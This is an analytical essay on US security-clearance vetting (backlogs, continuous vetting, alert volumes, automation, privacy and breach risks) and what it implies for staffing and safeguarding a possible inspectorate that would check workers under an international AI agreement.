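In 2015 hackers stole data on millions of people from the US government's vetting records. The breach greatly reduced the number of investigations the government could carry out, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) from the Performance Accountability Council, which coordinates vetting across US agencies. By 2018 about 725,000 cases were unfinished, and a Top Secret clearance took 411 days. Changes in policy and procedure cut the backlog to under 200,000 and the wait to 141 days by early 2021.

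At today's rate, 725,000 cases is only a little over four months of work. An agency that receives 2 million cases a year and completes 5% fewer than it receives would add 100,000 to its backlog every year, so a modest shortage of investigators soon becomes a long wait. Congress and the applicants notice the wait, which creates pressure to fix the problem. An inspectorate that interviews a random sample has no queue, so outsiders can't see its detection probability fall when it is short of staff.

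The larger reform was continuous vetting. Until the early 2020s, the government reinvestigated people with clearances every five or ten years. Automated checks of official records now alert it when something happens that might make a person less trustworthy. By the end of 2022 it had enrolled the whole national security workforce. The Defense Department reported that it learned of possible problems three years sooner on average for Top Secret holders and seven years sooner for Secret holders. These figures are plausible, because if problems arise at random, the average wait for the next scheduled investigation is 2.5 or five years, and many reinvestigations were probably late, which would make the wait longer.

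Continuous vetting removed a large amount of scheduled work, as the end of quarterly reactor visits did. In June 2026 the agency stopped offering the old reinvestigations almost entirely. But a person still has to find out what each alert means. About 3.8 million people are enrolled, so the rate of 1.13 new alerts per hundred people comes to about 43,000 alerts every quarter. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported in September 2026 that 948,000 of the people enrolled, about a quarter, worked for private companies, and that the agency had trouble contacting some of those who had triggered alerts.

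Between April and June 2026, the number of open investigations arising from these alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000. The council attributed the growth in the total backlog, from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000, to this increase and to a surge in requests from the military and other agencies. (The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report FY2026 Quarter 3* gives 121,000 for the same quarter, perhaps because it leaves out the follow-up cases.) Automation made monitoring faster and more thorough, but it also created bursts of work for investigators.

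The agency is also automating some of this work. By mid-2026, 39 of a planned 68 government agencies were using software that approves simple cases without manual review. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who wants AI to make "these little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a person. The government has been developing a new computer system for vetting since 2016, but GAO reports that the agency paused the programme in early 2024 after it missed several milestones. GAO also found that initial Top Secret clearances took steadily longer from 2022 to 2025, well after continuous vetting began.

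If 50,000 AI workers triggered alerts at the same rate, inspectors would receive about 2,260 a year. At one day per alert, handling them would take 23 inspectors, far fewer than the 309 needed for interviews in the largest case. But while an arrest or a large debt may suggest that someone would sell secrets, it would not reveal that a law-abiding engineer had joined a secret project on the government's orders. The US government also wants its own checks to work, whereas a government breaking an AI agreement could alter the records before inspectors saw them.

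Continuous vetting requires people to give up a lot of privacy. In February 2026 the investigating agency, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2026), extended Rap Back, which keeps people's fingerprints on file and reports later arrests, to more employees of private companies. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* warns that a secret government AI project might be unable to complete background checks on many of the people it wanted to hire, partly because many leading researchers come from abroad. An agreement that required similar checks could exclude the same people from ordinary AI jobs.

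The records are also a target for theft. The 2015 breach exposed data on about 21.5 million people, including spouses and others who never applied for a clearance. Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade* reports fears that delays to the new system have left similar weaknesses. An AI inspectorate could limit the damage by storing only names, employers and interview dates, and by deleting its notes once it had resolved any questions. A thief would still get a list of the people best able to build frontier AI, and the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists show how dangerous it can be to appear on such a list.
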